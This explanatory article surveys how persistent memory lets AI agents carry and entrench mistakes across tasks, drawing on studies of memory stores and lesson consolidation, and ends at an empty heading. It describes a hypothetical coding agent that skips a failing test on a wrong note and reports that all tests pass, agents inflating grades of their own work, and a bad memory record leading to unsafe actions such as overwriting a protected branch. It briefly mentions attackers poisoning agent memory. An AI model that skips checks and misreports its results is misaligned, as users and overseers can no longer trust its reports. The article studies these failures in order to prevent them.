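# How persistent memory spreads and entrenches the early mistakes of AI agents

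## How AI agents store and reuse their own experience

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a file editor or a web browser and acting on the results. Many agents now save notes, procedures and code during one task and reuse them in later ones, which developers call persistent memory. This saves an agent from working out the same thing twice, but it can also carry a mistake from one task into later ones.

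In a hypothetical case, a coding agent is repairing an online shop's payment code when the refund test fails. It runs the test again, and it passes. The agent concludes that the test server is flaky, meaning that it fails at random, and saves a note to skip the refund test in future because the server causes the failure. The real cause is a timing bug in the refund code that shows up only on some runs. A week later, a new session reads the note, skips the test and reports that all tests pass. Later sessions do the same, relying on the note instead of examining the test themselves.

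### Why agents forget between tasks

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned, and ordinary use doesn't change them. Information about the current task comes from the model's context, the text in its input: the request, the conversation so far, the files it has opened, and the output of its tools. Duke University's *Managing Context in Coding Agent Conversations* explains that each response from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, comes from the material that the application gives the model, even though Codex can seem to remember a whole project. The next session starts without that material.

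*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026), a survey of 435 works, explains an advantage of forgetting. If an agent resets after every task, its designer can reason about one task at a time and conclude that the agent is well behaved when its prompt is clean and its tool calls are authorised. This reasoning fails for an agent that carries information forward, because a fault may come from something it saved months ago, and inspecting the current prompt won't repair it.

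A memory store is text, code or data that is kept outside the model's weights and stays available for later tasks. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes one design, used in the company's service for running agents on its Claude models. The store is a collection of up to 2,000 text documents, which the agent sees as a folder. The agent reads and edits them with the same tools it uses on other files, and a short note in its standing instructions gives the folder's location. Several sessions can share one store. The model itself does not change, but two copies of it with different stores can behave quite differently.

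### Raw records, lessons and artifacts

A raw record is the stored log of one task: the request, what the agent did, what it observed and how the task ended. Research papers usually call it a "trajectory" or "episode". The session transcripts of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, are raw records. Claude Code deletes old transcripts after a retention period but keeps its memory files until the user or the agent edits or deletes them. In the payment case, the note could therefore remain after the log is deleted, and the log is the only evidence that the agent blamed the server based on a single rerun.

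A lesson is a rule, summary, strategy or skill that a model infers from raw records and stores for reuse. Claude Code writes such notes for itself through a feature called auto memory. At the start of every session, it loads an index of these notes along with CLAUDE.md, a file of project instructions that people write. The same input can therefore contain a convention that a team agreed on and a guess that an agent made halfway through a task. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Agent memory*, an overview of current products, warns that storing the two without clearly distinguishing them can give an observation more authority than it should have.

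In June 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* listed debugging insights among the things Claude saves in these notes, but by November Anthropic was telling users that Claude skips debugging fixes and anything else it can derive from the code. Claude now keeps four kinds of notes, which cover the user, corrections and approved approaches, the state of the project, and where to find outside information. The new rule would prevent some notes like the one in the payment case, but it might not prevent that one, because Claude can't tell from the code whether a server is reliable.

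Agents also write summaries in the middle of a task, because their context has a limited length. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes the usual remedy, in which Claude summarizes the older turns of the conversation and the service replaces them with the summary as the context fills. The summary serves the work in progress, so it is memory only in a loose sense, but like any lesson it replaces a record that the model no longer sees. The Agentic AI Foundation points out that a mistaken conclusion can survive in the summary after the supporting material has left the context. People cannot always check for such mistakes because OpenAI, for example, returns its compacted state in encrypted form, meant only for the model.

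An artifact is a product of earlier work that later work reuses directly, such as a script, a tool, a configuration file or a code base. Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills* describes a skill as a folder of instructions that may also hold scripts. The instructions are a lesson, and the scripts are artifacts. One command has Claude get a project running from a clean environment and then save a skill containing the install commands, settings and launch script that worked. Other agents in the same code repository follow that recipe instead of finding their own. When Claude runs a saved script, only the output enters its context, so it can run a bad script many times without seeing the code, whereas it has to read a bad lesson to apply it.

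### The memory loop

Let *M* stand for the contents of the memory store and *t* for a new task. Work begins with retrieval, which selects stored entries and places them in the model's input:

*C* = *R*(*t*, *M*)

Here *C* is the retrieved context and *R* is the retrieval method, which usually picks the entries most similar to the task. Claude Code instead loads the first 200 lines of the memory index, or the first 25 kilobytes if that is less, into every conversation. The agent opens the longer notes when it needs them. Any line near the top of the index is therefore loaded in every session on the project, whatever the task.

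The agent then acts on *t* with *C* in its input. Retrieved notes influence the model, but it doesn't always follow them. Anthropic describes them as context rather than enforced configuration, and warns that Claude may pick arbitrarily between contradictory instructions.

The work leaves a record *e* and an outcome. The outcome may come from a user, an automatic test, or the agent's own judgement. In the second session of the payment case, the outcome is "all tests pass", which is true of the tests that ran.

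Next the system writes to the store. In the simplest design it appends the new experience to what was there:

*M′* = *M* + (*t*, *e*, outcome)

Many products store a lesson instead of the full record, or alongside it. They differ in when they save it. Claude Code saves notes as it works. According to OpenAI's *Memories*, Codex waits until a conversation has been idle for some time, then turns it into memory files in the background. Codex users can choose one model to extract material from each conversation and another to consolidate it across conversations.

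Consolidation, in which a model rewrites raw records or older lessons into new lessons, is also the main tool for the last step, maintenance. Agents write to their stores piecemeal, so over many sessions the stores gather duplicates, contradictions and stale entries. Anthropic's *Dreams* describes a scheduled process, called a "dream", that reads a store together with 1 to 100 past transcripts and produces a new store with duplicates merged, outdated entries replaced and new insights added. The old store is unchanged, so a developer can compare the two and discard the new one. The process rewrites the whole collection, and an instruction to change one particular sentence generally has no effect, so developers have to make such corrections separately.

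GitHub also uses expiry to maintain the memory of Copilot, its coding assistant. GitHub deletes any entry that goes unused for 28 days, and the 28-day period may restart whenever Copilot validates the entry against the current code and uses it. A wrong entry that passes validation and stays in use will not expire.

These steps form a loop because *e* depends on *C*, which came from *M*. Old entries therefore reach *M′* both directly, as text still in the store, and indirectly, through what they led the agent to do and record. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) presents a formal model with the same dependence, but with memory updated after every action rather than every task. In that model, the new memory is a function of the old memory, the action and the observation that followed.

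### What counts as an error, and how errors spread

The word "error" covers three things here, and each needs a different repair. One is a false fact, such as a note that attributes a failure to the server when the server is fine. Someone who investigates the failure can correct the note.

Another mistake is applying a rule outside the conditions where it holds. If the server really had been unreliable that week, the note would have been good advice until an engineer fixed the server. Recording when the rule holds is better than deleting the note, which would be useful if the server failed again. Similarly, the Agentic AI Foundation points out that a user who chooses Python for one prototype has not declared a permanent preference. Ding and colleagues describe the same problem with procedures, where an agent derives a skill from one successful run and reuses it in a situation that it no longer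 fits.

The remaining kind of mistake is flawed code. For example, the agent might have written a script that runs every test except the one for refunds. Each later session that called the script would get a clean report, and correcting the agent's notes would not fix the script. A software flaw that an attacker can exploit is called a vulnerability.

Any of these can spread. Error propagation occurs when a later task retrieves the faulty entry and the entry affects the work, as when the second session reads the note and skips the test. Error reproduction occurs when the record of that affected work leads to a new entry with the same error. If the second session saves "refund test unreliable, skipped again", the store holds two wrong entries. The newer one looks like independent confirmation, and it remains even if the original is deleted.

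Entrenchment means that an error gets harder to correct as more stored material repeats it or depends on it. After a few months, the payment project might have five such notes, a summary that merges them and a test script built around them. To undo this, an operator needs provenance, a record of where each entry came from and which other entries went into it. The operator can then attempt a cascade deletion, which removes an entry and the entries derived from it.

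A generation is one round of using inherited material and producing material for the next round. The next round may involve the same agent, a different agent or a newly trained model. In an example from GitHub (2026), the code review agent learned a logging format, which Copilot's command-line tool then used to find the right log file. When developers train new models on the output of earlier ones, quality or variety can fall with each generation, an effect known as model collapse.

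In deliberate poisoning, an attacker plants a false entry in an agent's memory store to steer later work, whereas an honest error comes from the agent's own misreading or faulty inference. Later sessions read both as trusted memory, a danger that Anthropic points out to developers who let agents write to their stores.

### Why developers want memory

An agent without memory has to rediscover in every session how to build a project, which conventions the team follows and which approaches have already failed. Its users have to repeat their corrections. Claude Code has auto memory on by default when it runs on a user's own machine, while the equivalent in OpenAI's Codex is off until the user enables it.

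Memory also often raises agents' success rates. Blockchain.News' *GitHub Copilot Gains Cross-Agent Memory System in Public Preview* reports that, in a controlled test by GitHub, developers merged 90% of the code changes Copilot proposed with memory and 83% of those it proposed without. A merge shows that developers accepted the change, but they can miss a hidden bug. Anthropic's customers report larger gains. The retailer Rakuten credits memory with 97% fewer first-pass errors, according to Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, and Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) reports that the legal software company Harvey completed about six times as many tasks in its own tests after it adopted dreaming. These figures are harder to interpret because both come from product announcements that do not explain how the customers made the comparison. GitHub's biggest concern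 about memory was the effect of outdated, incorrect or maliciously planted memories.

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Memory in Language Agents*, offer a way to put benefit and harm on one scale. They define the realised value of a store as

*V*(*M*) = loss with an empty store − loss with *M*

where loss is the expected cost of the agent's mistakes. The value can be positive, zero or negative, because it depends on how the agent uses the store as well as on what the store contains. In their worked example an agent must judge whether two parts of a software release are ready and whether the joint release can go ahead. Each part is ready with probability one half, and a mistake about the joint release costs twice as much as a mistake about either part. With no memory the best possible expected loss is 3/8. A store that holds the true status of one part brings it down to 1/4.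 But an agent that falls back on a default plan whenever either fact is missing still loses 3/8, so for that agent the store is worth nothing, although everything in it is correct.

By this measure, the note about the refund test has negative value whenever it hides a real bug. The same store might also contain a note explaining how to start the shop's database, which would save some work in every session. An operator who emptied the store to remove the bad note would also lose the useful one.

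## How a stored mistake is retrieved and repeated

When an agent searches its memory store, it usually gets back the entries that most resemble the current task, whether or not those entries are right. It then tends to do what they show, which helps if the earlier work was sound but otherwise repeats its mistakes.

### Experience-following

The closer a new task is to a stored one, the closer the agent's output is to the stored output. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) named this tendency experience-following in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*. The agents in their study place raw records in the model's input as worked examples, and the model follows an example more strictly when it closely matches the task.

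For every task, Xiong and colleagues scored how closely the task resembled a stored one and how closely the agent's output resembled the stored output. For an agent that writes code to answer questions about health records, they used an embedding model to turn each question into a list of numbers, and measured the similarity of two questions by the cosine of the angle between their lists. They then used a plagiarism detector for code to compare the new program with the stored one. The two scores rose together, but the plots show running averages over a growing store, so this may partly be because both scores rise with time. For a second agent, which plans routes for a car, the paper's appendix instead describes a comparison with the correct route, which would measure accuracy more than copying. The experiments that changed what was in the store give stronger evidence.

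### Four rules for adding records

Those experiments used three agents, mostly running on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. EHRAgent, the health-records agent, answered 2,392 questions and retrieved four records for each. AgentDriver planned a car's path in 2,000 traffic situations and retrieved the closest record each time. The third agent used features of network traffic from connected devices to identify the type of attack, if any. It handled 1,200 cases and retrieved three records for each. AgentDriver started with 180 records and the other two agents with 100 each.

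Each agent worked through its tasks in sequence under four memory rules. With fixed memory, it added nothing to its starting records. Under the add-all rule, it stored every task it attempted. Under the coarse rule, a language model decided which attempts to keep, and for EHRAgent this decision was just the model's own signal that it had finished. Under the strict rule, the agent kept an attempt only if it agreed with the known correct answer. Xiong and colleagues call this human evaluation, though they simulated the human with this check.

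| Rule | Health records: accuracy (final records) | Driving: success rate (final records) | Network intrusion: accuracy (final records) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed memory | 16.89% (100) | 40.53% (180) | 60.25% (100) |
| Add all | 13.04% (2,411) | 32.48% (2,125) | 60.00% (1,300) |
| Coarse filter | 31.35% (1,881) | 37.03% (1,161) | 60.67% (1,083) |
| Strict filter | 38.86% (1,012) | 50.94% (1,178) | 63.33% (860) |

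Without a filter, the health-records agent did worse with 2,411 records than with its original 100, and the driving agent lost eight percentage points. With the strict filter, both agents did much better than with fixed memory. The coarse filter was less dependable, nearly doubling accuracy on health records but leaving the driving agent below its starting point.

The intrusion agent barely changed under any rule. One possible reason is that it was right about 60% of the time, so most of what it stored was correct. Under the add-all rule, the health-records agent was wrong on about seven tasks in eight, so nearly all of its new examples were bad. If this explanation is right, storing everything is most dangerous for an agent that still performs poorly.

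Similarity search doesn't filter out stored mistakes, because a failed attempt at a task closely resembles the task. *Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports a test in which 75% of the entries written to the store were failed attempts at the same tasks. The store that kept every entry had the highest average similarity between query and results, at 0.87, but its precision, the share of the top five results that were useful, was only 12.4%. It is still unknown whether agents in ordinary use store this many failures.

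### Comparison with error-free memory

A large memory store might hurt an agent through its size alone. To separate that effect from the effect of stored mistakes, Xiong and colleagues reran the driving agent with the same retrieved situations but replaced its stored routes with the correct ones. Any difference between the two runs came from mistakes in the records.

The agent immediately performed worse than the version with correct routes under every rule. The gap kept widening with the add-all rule and the coarse filter, as the agent copied flawed routes and stored the results as new examples. Storing those results is error reproduction, although Xiong and colleagues use "error propagation" for the whole cycle. The gap closed with the strict filter, and the agent slightly outperformed the version with correct routes after roughly 2,000 tasks.

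The error-free versions of the add-all and coarse runs performed about equally well, even though one store held nearly twice as many records. This suggests that the add-all rule hurt performance by storing wrong records, and that the extra volume mattered little. In a separate test, Xiong and colleagues added random noise to the routes in the driving agent's starting memory. Performance fell quickly within 500 tasks even though the agent stored nothing new, so retrieval alone was enough to spread the errors.

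### Rules for deleting records

Xiong and colleagues also tested what happens when an agent removes records as it goes. Their periodic rule deletes records that the agent has rarely retrieved. For health records, it removed anything that had gone unused for 200 tasks. Their history-based rule instead looks at how well the agent did when it used a record. If a record has been in use for *n* tasks with scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, the rule deletes it when *n* is large enough and

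(*s*₁ + … + *s*ₙ) / *n* ≤ *β*

where *β* is a chosen threshold. The minimum was five retrievals, so that one unlucky task would not condemn a useful record.

When the scores came from the answer key, the history-based rule raised accuracy from 38.89% to 42.65% on health records and from 63.33% to 67.67% on network intrusion. The periodic rule had little effect on accuracy but greatly reduced storage. With both rules, the health-records agent reached 42.88% accuracy with 248 records, about a quarter of the number it kept without deletion.

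When a language model supplied the scores, the history-based rule lowered accuracy on network intrusion from 60.67% to 53.08% and the driving agent's success rate by three points. The model misjudged some good records and deleted them. The rule would also fail to remove the note about the refund test, because the agent reports that all tests pass in every session that follows the note.

Real agents seldom have an answer key, and many grade their own work. Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, studied what this does to a store that attaches a score to each record. They write the influence of record *i* as

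influence(*i*) = *π*(*i*) × *τ*(*Q*ᵢ)

where *π* is the chance of retrieving the record, *Q*ᵢ is its stored score and *τ* is how much the agent trusts a record with that score. Suppose a wrong record deserves a score of 0 but the agent gives it *b*. Even if retrieval ignores scores entirely, the record's influence grows by a factor of *τ*(*b*)/*τ*(0), because the agent sees the score and trusts the record more.

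Self-graded memory can still improve accuracy. On BIRD, a benchmark in which models turn questions into database queries, Asadolahi and colleagues measured 52.4% accuracy without memory and 54.0% with self-graded memory. Accuracy rose to 56.9% when they lowered the inflated scores, which they did without using the correct answers.

### When a correct record misleads

Some records do harm even though they contain nothing false. Xiong and colleagues found stored examples whose tasks looked similar to new ones but whose outputs were of little use for the new tasks. They call this problem misaligned experience replay. Much of the benefit of the history-based rule seems to come from removing such records. *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents* (2026) also concludes, from several earlier studies, that a record can be relevant and have worked before, yet be useless now.

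*STRATA* (2026) describes an extreme case from ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of science experiments. In a group of tasks about finding living things, an agent retrieved a procedure for a similar-looking task with the opposite goal and followed it word for word. The agent scored −100 with one model and −80 with another, while an agent with no memory solved the task.

A stored fact can also become wrong between one task and the next. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) follows Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 through a set of video games. In one game, the horizontal controls reverse between levels 4 and 5 and again before level 6. In all three runs, the agent carried the level 4 direction into level 5, where it was wrong. In one run, it then saved the corrected direction, which worked for level 5 but was wrong in level 6. In the other two, it stopped treating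 the direction as fixed and rewrote its script so that the direction had to be supplied each time. In those runs, it tried both directions at level 6 and found the right one within a few actions.

### Do newer models still follow bad records?

GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024 and is far weaker than current models. Xiong and colleagues repeated some of the driving experiments with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 and saw the same trends, but they tested only fixed memory and the strict filter on those models. Their finding that storing everything is worse than storing nothing new therefore comes from GPT-4o-mini alone.

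Storing failures doesn't always make an agent worse. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) later tested three newer open models on simulated household tasks, online shopping and science experiments. Agents that stored raw records of their attempts, including whether each had succeeded, beat agents without memory in all nine combinations of model and task, by between 4.7 and 23.3 percentage points. These results are not quite comparable with those of Xiong and colleagues, because the newer agents' records included outcomes and Xiong and colleagues' baseline agent already had a set of correct examples.

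Models that reason before answering may also be less prone to copying. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, asked models to keep a running total over many turns and planted errors in the earlier turns. The more errors a model's past answers contained, the more new ones it made. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reasoned before answering did not. These tests took place within one conversation, where the model had everything it needed to compute each step, but a stored note often gives a conclusion without the evidence for it.

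Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, tested whether current models follow a misleading note when they do have the evidence. Each of 11 models chose between two tools, with a long log showing which one was more reliable. The model also saw that the better tool had just failed by chance, along with a lesson it had written about that failure. With this lesson, the models chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time on average, compared with 0.4% when the note was irrelevant. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool after the failure, while Qwen 3.8 Max did so in 39.1% of cases.

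Some of these choices may have been reasonable. Half of the logs had no information about whether failures were independent, so a recent failure could have signaled a continuing problem. The effect was about 18 percentage points with those logs and 4 points with logs that ruled this out.

Whether a model repeats a stored mistake also depends on whether the correct conclusion is stored with it. In *The Delegation Danger Band*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) gave small Qwen3 models up to 32 copies of an outdated conclusion. When the input also included the current conclusion, models with 4 billion or more parameters almost never followed the outdated one. Without the current conclusion, the four models tested followed the outdated one in 69% to 97% of cases, although the input still held enough data to work out the right answer. The larger models had avoided the mistake by comparing the two conclusions.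 All the models had their reasoning mode switched off, so the result may not hold for the strongest current systems.

One wrong memory entry can still make a recent model fail badly. *StateWise* (Peng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) ran GPT-5.6 Sol on 150 coding cases and changed a single memory record. For example, a record might wrongly list a shared code branch as unprotected, which could lead the agent to overwrite it. Correct outcomes fell from 80.7% to 38.7%, and unsafe actions rose from none to 42.7%. Deleting the record reduced unsafe actions to 9.3% but raised correct outcomes only to 45.3%, because the agent had also lost information it needed.

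Peng and colleagues then ran sequences of four tasks that shared a store. After the first task, agents with the wrong record succeeded 1.0% of the time, against 91.7% with the correct one. The tasks were designed to depend on the record, and an agent with no memory failed all of them, so the results do not show how often one bad entry would matter in ordinary work. Peng and colleagues also found some evidence of similar failures in 100 sessions with real users, including 40 likely cases where an agent kept relying on old information despite evidence against it. They used a model to find the cases, then checked the cited turns and their order.

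### Two routes from a wrong answer

In a conversation, a mistake can reach later answers through the user as well as through memory. Suppose a user has a deadline on 21 May and an assistant says it is 12 May. The assistant may save the wrong date. The user may also believe it and ask what to finish by the 12th, which puts the error into the next question.

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Become Memories*, separated these effects with a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. Each turn has a question *Q*, a memory state *M* and an answer *A*. The question and the memory both influence the answer. The next memory state depends on the previous memory, question and answer, and the next question depends on the previous answer. A wrong answer in turn 1 can therefore reach turn 2 by two routes:

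*A*₁ → *M*₂ → *A*₂ (through memory)

*A*₁ → *Q*₂ → *A*₂ (through the user's next question)

To measure each route, Xiao and colleagues wrote a correct and a wrong version of the same answer, which differed only in the claim they were testing. They then ran the conversation four times from that point, with a larger language model playing the user. Each of these counterfactual runs shows what would have happened if the error had entered in a different way.

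| Run | Answer that the memory system received | Answer that the simulated user received |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Correct | Correct |
| Memory only | Wrong | Correct |
| Question only | Correct | Wrong |
| Both | Wrong | Wrong |

Let *Y* be some measure of the error's presence, averaged over all conversations. The pathway effects are then

total effect = *Y*(both) − *Y*(clean)

memory effect = *Y*(memory only) − *Y*(clean)

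question effect = *Y*(question only) − *Y*(clean)

interaction = total effect − memory effect − question effect

Suppose the error appeared in 60% of answers when it entered by both routes, 50% by memory alone, 20% by the question alone and none in the clean run. The interaction would be −10 points. A negative interaction means that some answers would have been wrong through either route. The labels describe only how the error first enters. Each conversation then runs freely, so an error that entered through a question can later end up in memory.

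Xiao and colleagues measured the error's influence in four ways. They checked whether it was still in memory, whether it appeared in the assistant's ordinary answers, and whether the assistant repeated it when asked directly about the fact. They also compared the probabilities the model assigned to the wrong and correct answers, which can reveal a leaning toward the wrong answer even when the error doesn't appear in the text.

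The experiment used 144 constructed conversations of 15 turns each, with an error inserted at turn 3. The conversations covered six kinds of information, such as preferences, plans and routines. The assistants were Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and OLMo3-7B-Instruct, two small open models. Xiao and colleagues kept only the conversations in which the error reached memory, 125 for Qwen and 120 for OLMo, so the results do not measure how often an error gets saved.

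The error usually faded from ordinary answers. One turn after it entered through both the memory and question routes, its total effect on these answers was 58 percentage points for Qwen and 64 for OLMo. Twelve turns later, the effect was 4 and 7 points. The error lasted longer in memory and in replies to direct questions, so an assistant could stop mentioning a wrong fact but still give it when asked. The memory route had a larger and longer-lasting effect on both, while the effect of the question route depended more on whether the user returned to the subject. The interaction between the two routes was mostly negative or close to zero.

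How long the error stayed also depended on the memory design. In one design, a model rewrote the whole memory after each turn, and the error gradually disappeared. In the other, each exchange remained a separate entry, and the wrong entry stayed throughout. Rewriting can remove a mistake, but it can also introduce new ones.

Xiao and colleagues then tried to undo the error's effects three turns later by restoring the conversation, the memory, or both to their state in the clean run. They measured how much more often the error still appeared in answers to direct questions than in the clean run.

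| Repair | Remaining effect | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.178 | – |
| Question | 0.129 | 27.5% |
| Memory | 0.053 | 70.2% |
| Both | 0.003 | 98.3% |

Based on these figures, correcting the assistant in conversation but not its memory would leave most of the problem. Repairing only the memory leaves less of it, but some remains because the user's questions and the assistant's earlier answers still contain the mistake.

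Xiao and colleagues tested the repair only on the Qwen model with the rewritten memory. They had a clean run to copy from, whereas an operator would have to work out what the memory should have said. The ordering of the two routes is better supported, since it appeared in both models and held when a different model rejudged all the answers. But these were conversations with small models. An agent that edits files can also pass on an error through the scripts it saves, and the graph leaves out that route.

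## How summarising experience into lessons introduces errors

A memory store can fill up with errors even when every raw record is correct, because a model may draw the wrong lesson from those records. Suppose an agent correctly records that it skipped the refund test because the shop's test server was down for maintenance one morning. A model that condenses this record might write "skip the refund test if it fails" and leave out the maintenance. When it later merges this lesson with others, it has only the short version to work from.

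### Consolidation as repeated rewriting

The simplest way to consolidate raw records *e*₁ to *e*ₙ is to give the model all of them at once:

*L* = *S*(*e*₁, …, *e*ₙ)

Here *S* is the summarising step and *L* is the resulting set of lessons. Many agents instead update their lessons whenever a new record arrives:

*L*ₖ = *S*(*L*ₖ₋₁, *e*ₖ)

If the system discards each record after using it, any information that step *k* omits is missing from every later step unless a new record supplies it again. A false statement added at step *k* becomes part of the input to step *k* + 1, where nothing marks it as less reliable than the rest.

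The summaries agents write in the middle of a task have the same structure. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) notes that each new summary in deployed agents builds on the previous one, so if a single summary can't preserve an answer, a series can't either. Qualifications seem especially fragile. In *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026), they drifted as a model repeatedly consolidated the same memories, and both distorted and missing memories led to more failures later.

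The loss can also happen all at once. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) followed an agent on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated everyday apps, while a model rewrote the agent's whole memory at each step. At step 60, the memory held 18,282 tokens (words or parts of words) and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut the memory to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved with no memory.

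### Wrong lessons from correct solutions

In May 2026, researchers published a large set of experiments on consolidation, which they later extended. Their cleanest test used 19 puzzles modelled on the ARC-AGI benchmark. Each puzzle shows pairs of coloured grids, and the model has to write a program that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. GPT-5.4 had solved all 19 without memory. The researchers then gave it correct programs for the same puzzles and had it write lessons from them, so no mistake in the lessons could have come from a failed attempt.

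After consolidating all the solutions at once, GPT-5.4 solved 18 of the 19 puzzles. When it instead consolidated them one at a time and went through the set ten times, it solved only 10 puzzles.

The memory from one such run helps explain the drop. The 19 puzzles were of six types, but after ten rounds the memory held a single lesson, which suited only one type. The lesson was to treat the largest object as a frame, erase the frame and everything outside it, and hollow out whatever was inside. The team then gave GPT-5.4 a new puzzle whose rule was to erase every object of one colour. Without memory, GPT-5.4 wrote a program that passed all ten tests, but with the lesson in its input, it wrote one that looked for a frame and failed all ten.

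When the team repeated the main experiment ten times, average accuracy was 55.8% after one-at-a-time consolidation and 70.0% after consolidation in a single batch. The gap between the two methods remained, but the single batch no longer looked harmless. Part of the fall from 100% may have occurred because the team picked puzzles that GPT-5.4 had already solved. The model doesn't solve such puzzles every time, so its score would probably have dropped on a retest even without memory.

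A larger test avoids most of this problem. It used 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved in at least half of its attempts without memory, with an average of 58.5%. Accuracy fell from 55.1% after one round of consolidation to 38.5% after ten. The choice of puzzles can't explain that decline, because the team chose them using only the runs without memory. After ten rounds, the model failed all ten attempts on each of 13 puzzles.

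### Other memory systems and stronger models

The team next tested seven published memory systems on simulated apps (AppWorld), online shopping and science experiments. They used GPT-5.4-mini for all three and Claude Sonnet 5 for the first two. Every system finished below its best score in at least one setting, and on AppWorld the drops ranged from 4 to 50 percentage points. This measure somewhat overstates the problem, because random variation alone will usually leave the final score below the best one.

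A model that manages its own memory might avoid the damage. The team tested this using OpenCode, a general-purpose coding agent, letting each of four models inspect, revise and delete its own entries at maximum reasoning effort. Each model worked through 400 updates, during which the team tested it on 50 puzzles.

| Model | No memory | Best score (updates so far) | After 400 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
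| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% (32) | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% (64) | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% (64) | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% (128) | 18% |

All four improved and then declined. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro ended up worse than without memory, while Claude Sonnet 5 kept about half of its gain. GPT-5.5's rise from 78% to 80% is only one extra puzzle out of 50, so its results show a loss but hardly any earlier benefit.

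The team also tested whether long inputs were to blame by padding the input with unrelated puzzles, up to about 790,000 tokens. This lowered accuracy by less than four points. An automatic prompt optimiser raised accuracy with a damaged memory from 47.9% to 66.3%, but its final instructions were for the solver to treat any stored strategy as a tentative hint and ignore it if it conflicted with the examples.

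### How lessons go wrong

The team identified three kinds of faulty lesson, one of which comes from grouping unlike experiences together. In one run, GPT-5.4 studied a puzzle in which the solver keeps only the objects inside a frame. Its lesson added that the solver should look outside the frame for an object of the same shape and copy its colour into the centre of the matching object inside. The extra steps resemble parts of two other puzzle types, but no type in the set combined them. In a version where it could keep raw records, the model was eventually able to tell the types apart, and had stored examples of all six after 71 updates.

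Lessons can also lose the conditions under which they apply when a model repeatedly rewrites them. GPT-5-nano, a small model, rewrote a set of lessons about simulated household tasks 200 times. The original lessons advised using the desk lamp for tasks that involve examining something under a light. By the end, 21 of the 38 lessons began with advice to always light the target with the lamp, although only 8 of the 48 test tasks involved a lamp. A larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, completed 41 of the test tasks with the original lessons, 22 with the final ones and 19 without memory.

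A lesson about online shopping had a similar fault. GPT-5.4-mini drew it from 128 purchases that had all earned a perfect score. The lesson was to go to the next page of results if the first page had no plausible match, but it didn't specify what counted as a match or when to stop. In 50 test tasks, the agent turned the page 421 times and made 7 perfect purchases. When the team removed that lesson and left the other seven, page turns fell to 181 and perfect purchases rose to 14.

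The third fault is overfitting, in which a lesson fits the examples behind it too closely. After repeated consolidation of puzzles of one type, the model could still solve the exact puzzles it had seen but failed on simple variations. One lesson from the household tasks was to put a heated mug in the cabinet, although other heating tasks end at a countertop or a shelf.

Models can also invent rules from failed attempts. In another run, the team showed GPT-5.4 its failed programs along with its successful ones, expecting it to discard bad lessons. Several of the failed programs contained a line that erased the leftmost cell of a row. The model treated this bug as a deliberate technique and wrote a lesson about repairing letter-like shapes by shifting one of their strokes. No puzzle in the set involved such repairs, but two of the five lessons in the final memory described them.

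Some memory systems count votes for each lesson, but this may offer little protection against errors because a lesson can keep its old votes after successive edits replace its content. One such system, ExpeL, adds a vote whenever a model agrees with a lesson or edits it. In its developers' test, the top lesson began with 28 votes and specific advice about using one object to examine another. After 200 updates it had 99 votes, and its advice was to prioritise actions that advance the current subgoal, which an agent would do anyway.

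### Which part of the update does the damage

To find the cause, the team gave GPT-5.4 a stream of 400 puzzles with their solutions, one per update, and restricted what it could see or change each time. Without memory, the model solved 38.6% of the test puzzles.

| What the model could do at each update | Accuracy after 400 updates |
|---|---|
| Add, delete and rewrite lessons | 43.2% |
| Only add lessons | 50.0% |
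| Add and delete lessons | 64.0% |
| Only add lessons, without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
| Keep the raw records and write no lessons | 76.6% |

The model could add and delete lessons in both the first and third rows, which differ only in whether it could edit existing ones. Forbidding edits raised accuracy by 20.8 points. The second and third rows differ only in whether the model could delete whole lessons, and allowing this raised accuracy by 14 points.

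The second and fourth rows show how old lessons affect new ones. In both, the model could only add lessons, but accuracy was 20 points higher when it couldn't see the ones it had already written. A model that reads a faulty lesson while writing the next one tends to reproduce the fault.

The last gap, between 70.0% and 76.6%, is the accuracy lost by summarising each solution for the first time, without interference from earlier lessons. Some of this drop may come from losing the exact code. When the team stored the raw records as plain-language descriptions instead of programs, accuracy was 70.4%, about the same as with the best lessons.

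The team repeated the runs in the first and last rows ten times but reported no repeats for the three rows in between. Accuracy in the first row had a standard deviation of 6.8 points, so its difference from the second row could be due to chance. The effect of hiding old lessons also depends on how often the model updates them. When the model received eight puzzles per update, hiding old lessons no longer helped and in most comparisons made results worse. With fewer updates, a faulty lesson has fewer chances to affect the next one, and seeing the old lessons helps the model work out where new material belongs. Hiding them is also impractical because the model can't tell what it has already covered, and its memory grew to almost five times as many entries until it no longer fit in the context.

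Larger batches were a more practical way to improve accuracy. With full rewriting, accuracy after 400 puzzles was 43.2% when the model received one puzzle per update and 59.0% when it received 32. Receiving more puzzles at a time made it easier for the model to group related ones.

### Keeping the raw records

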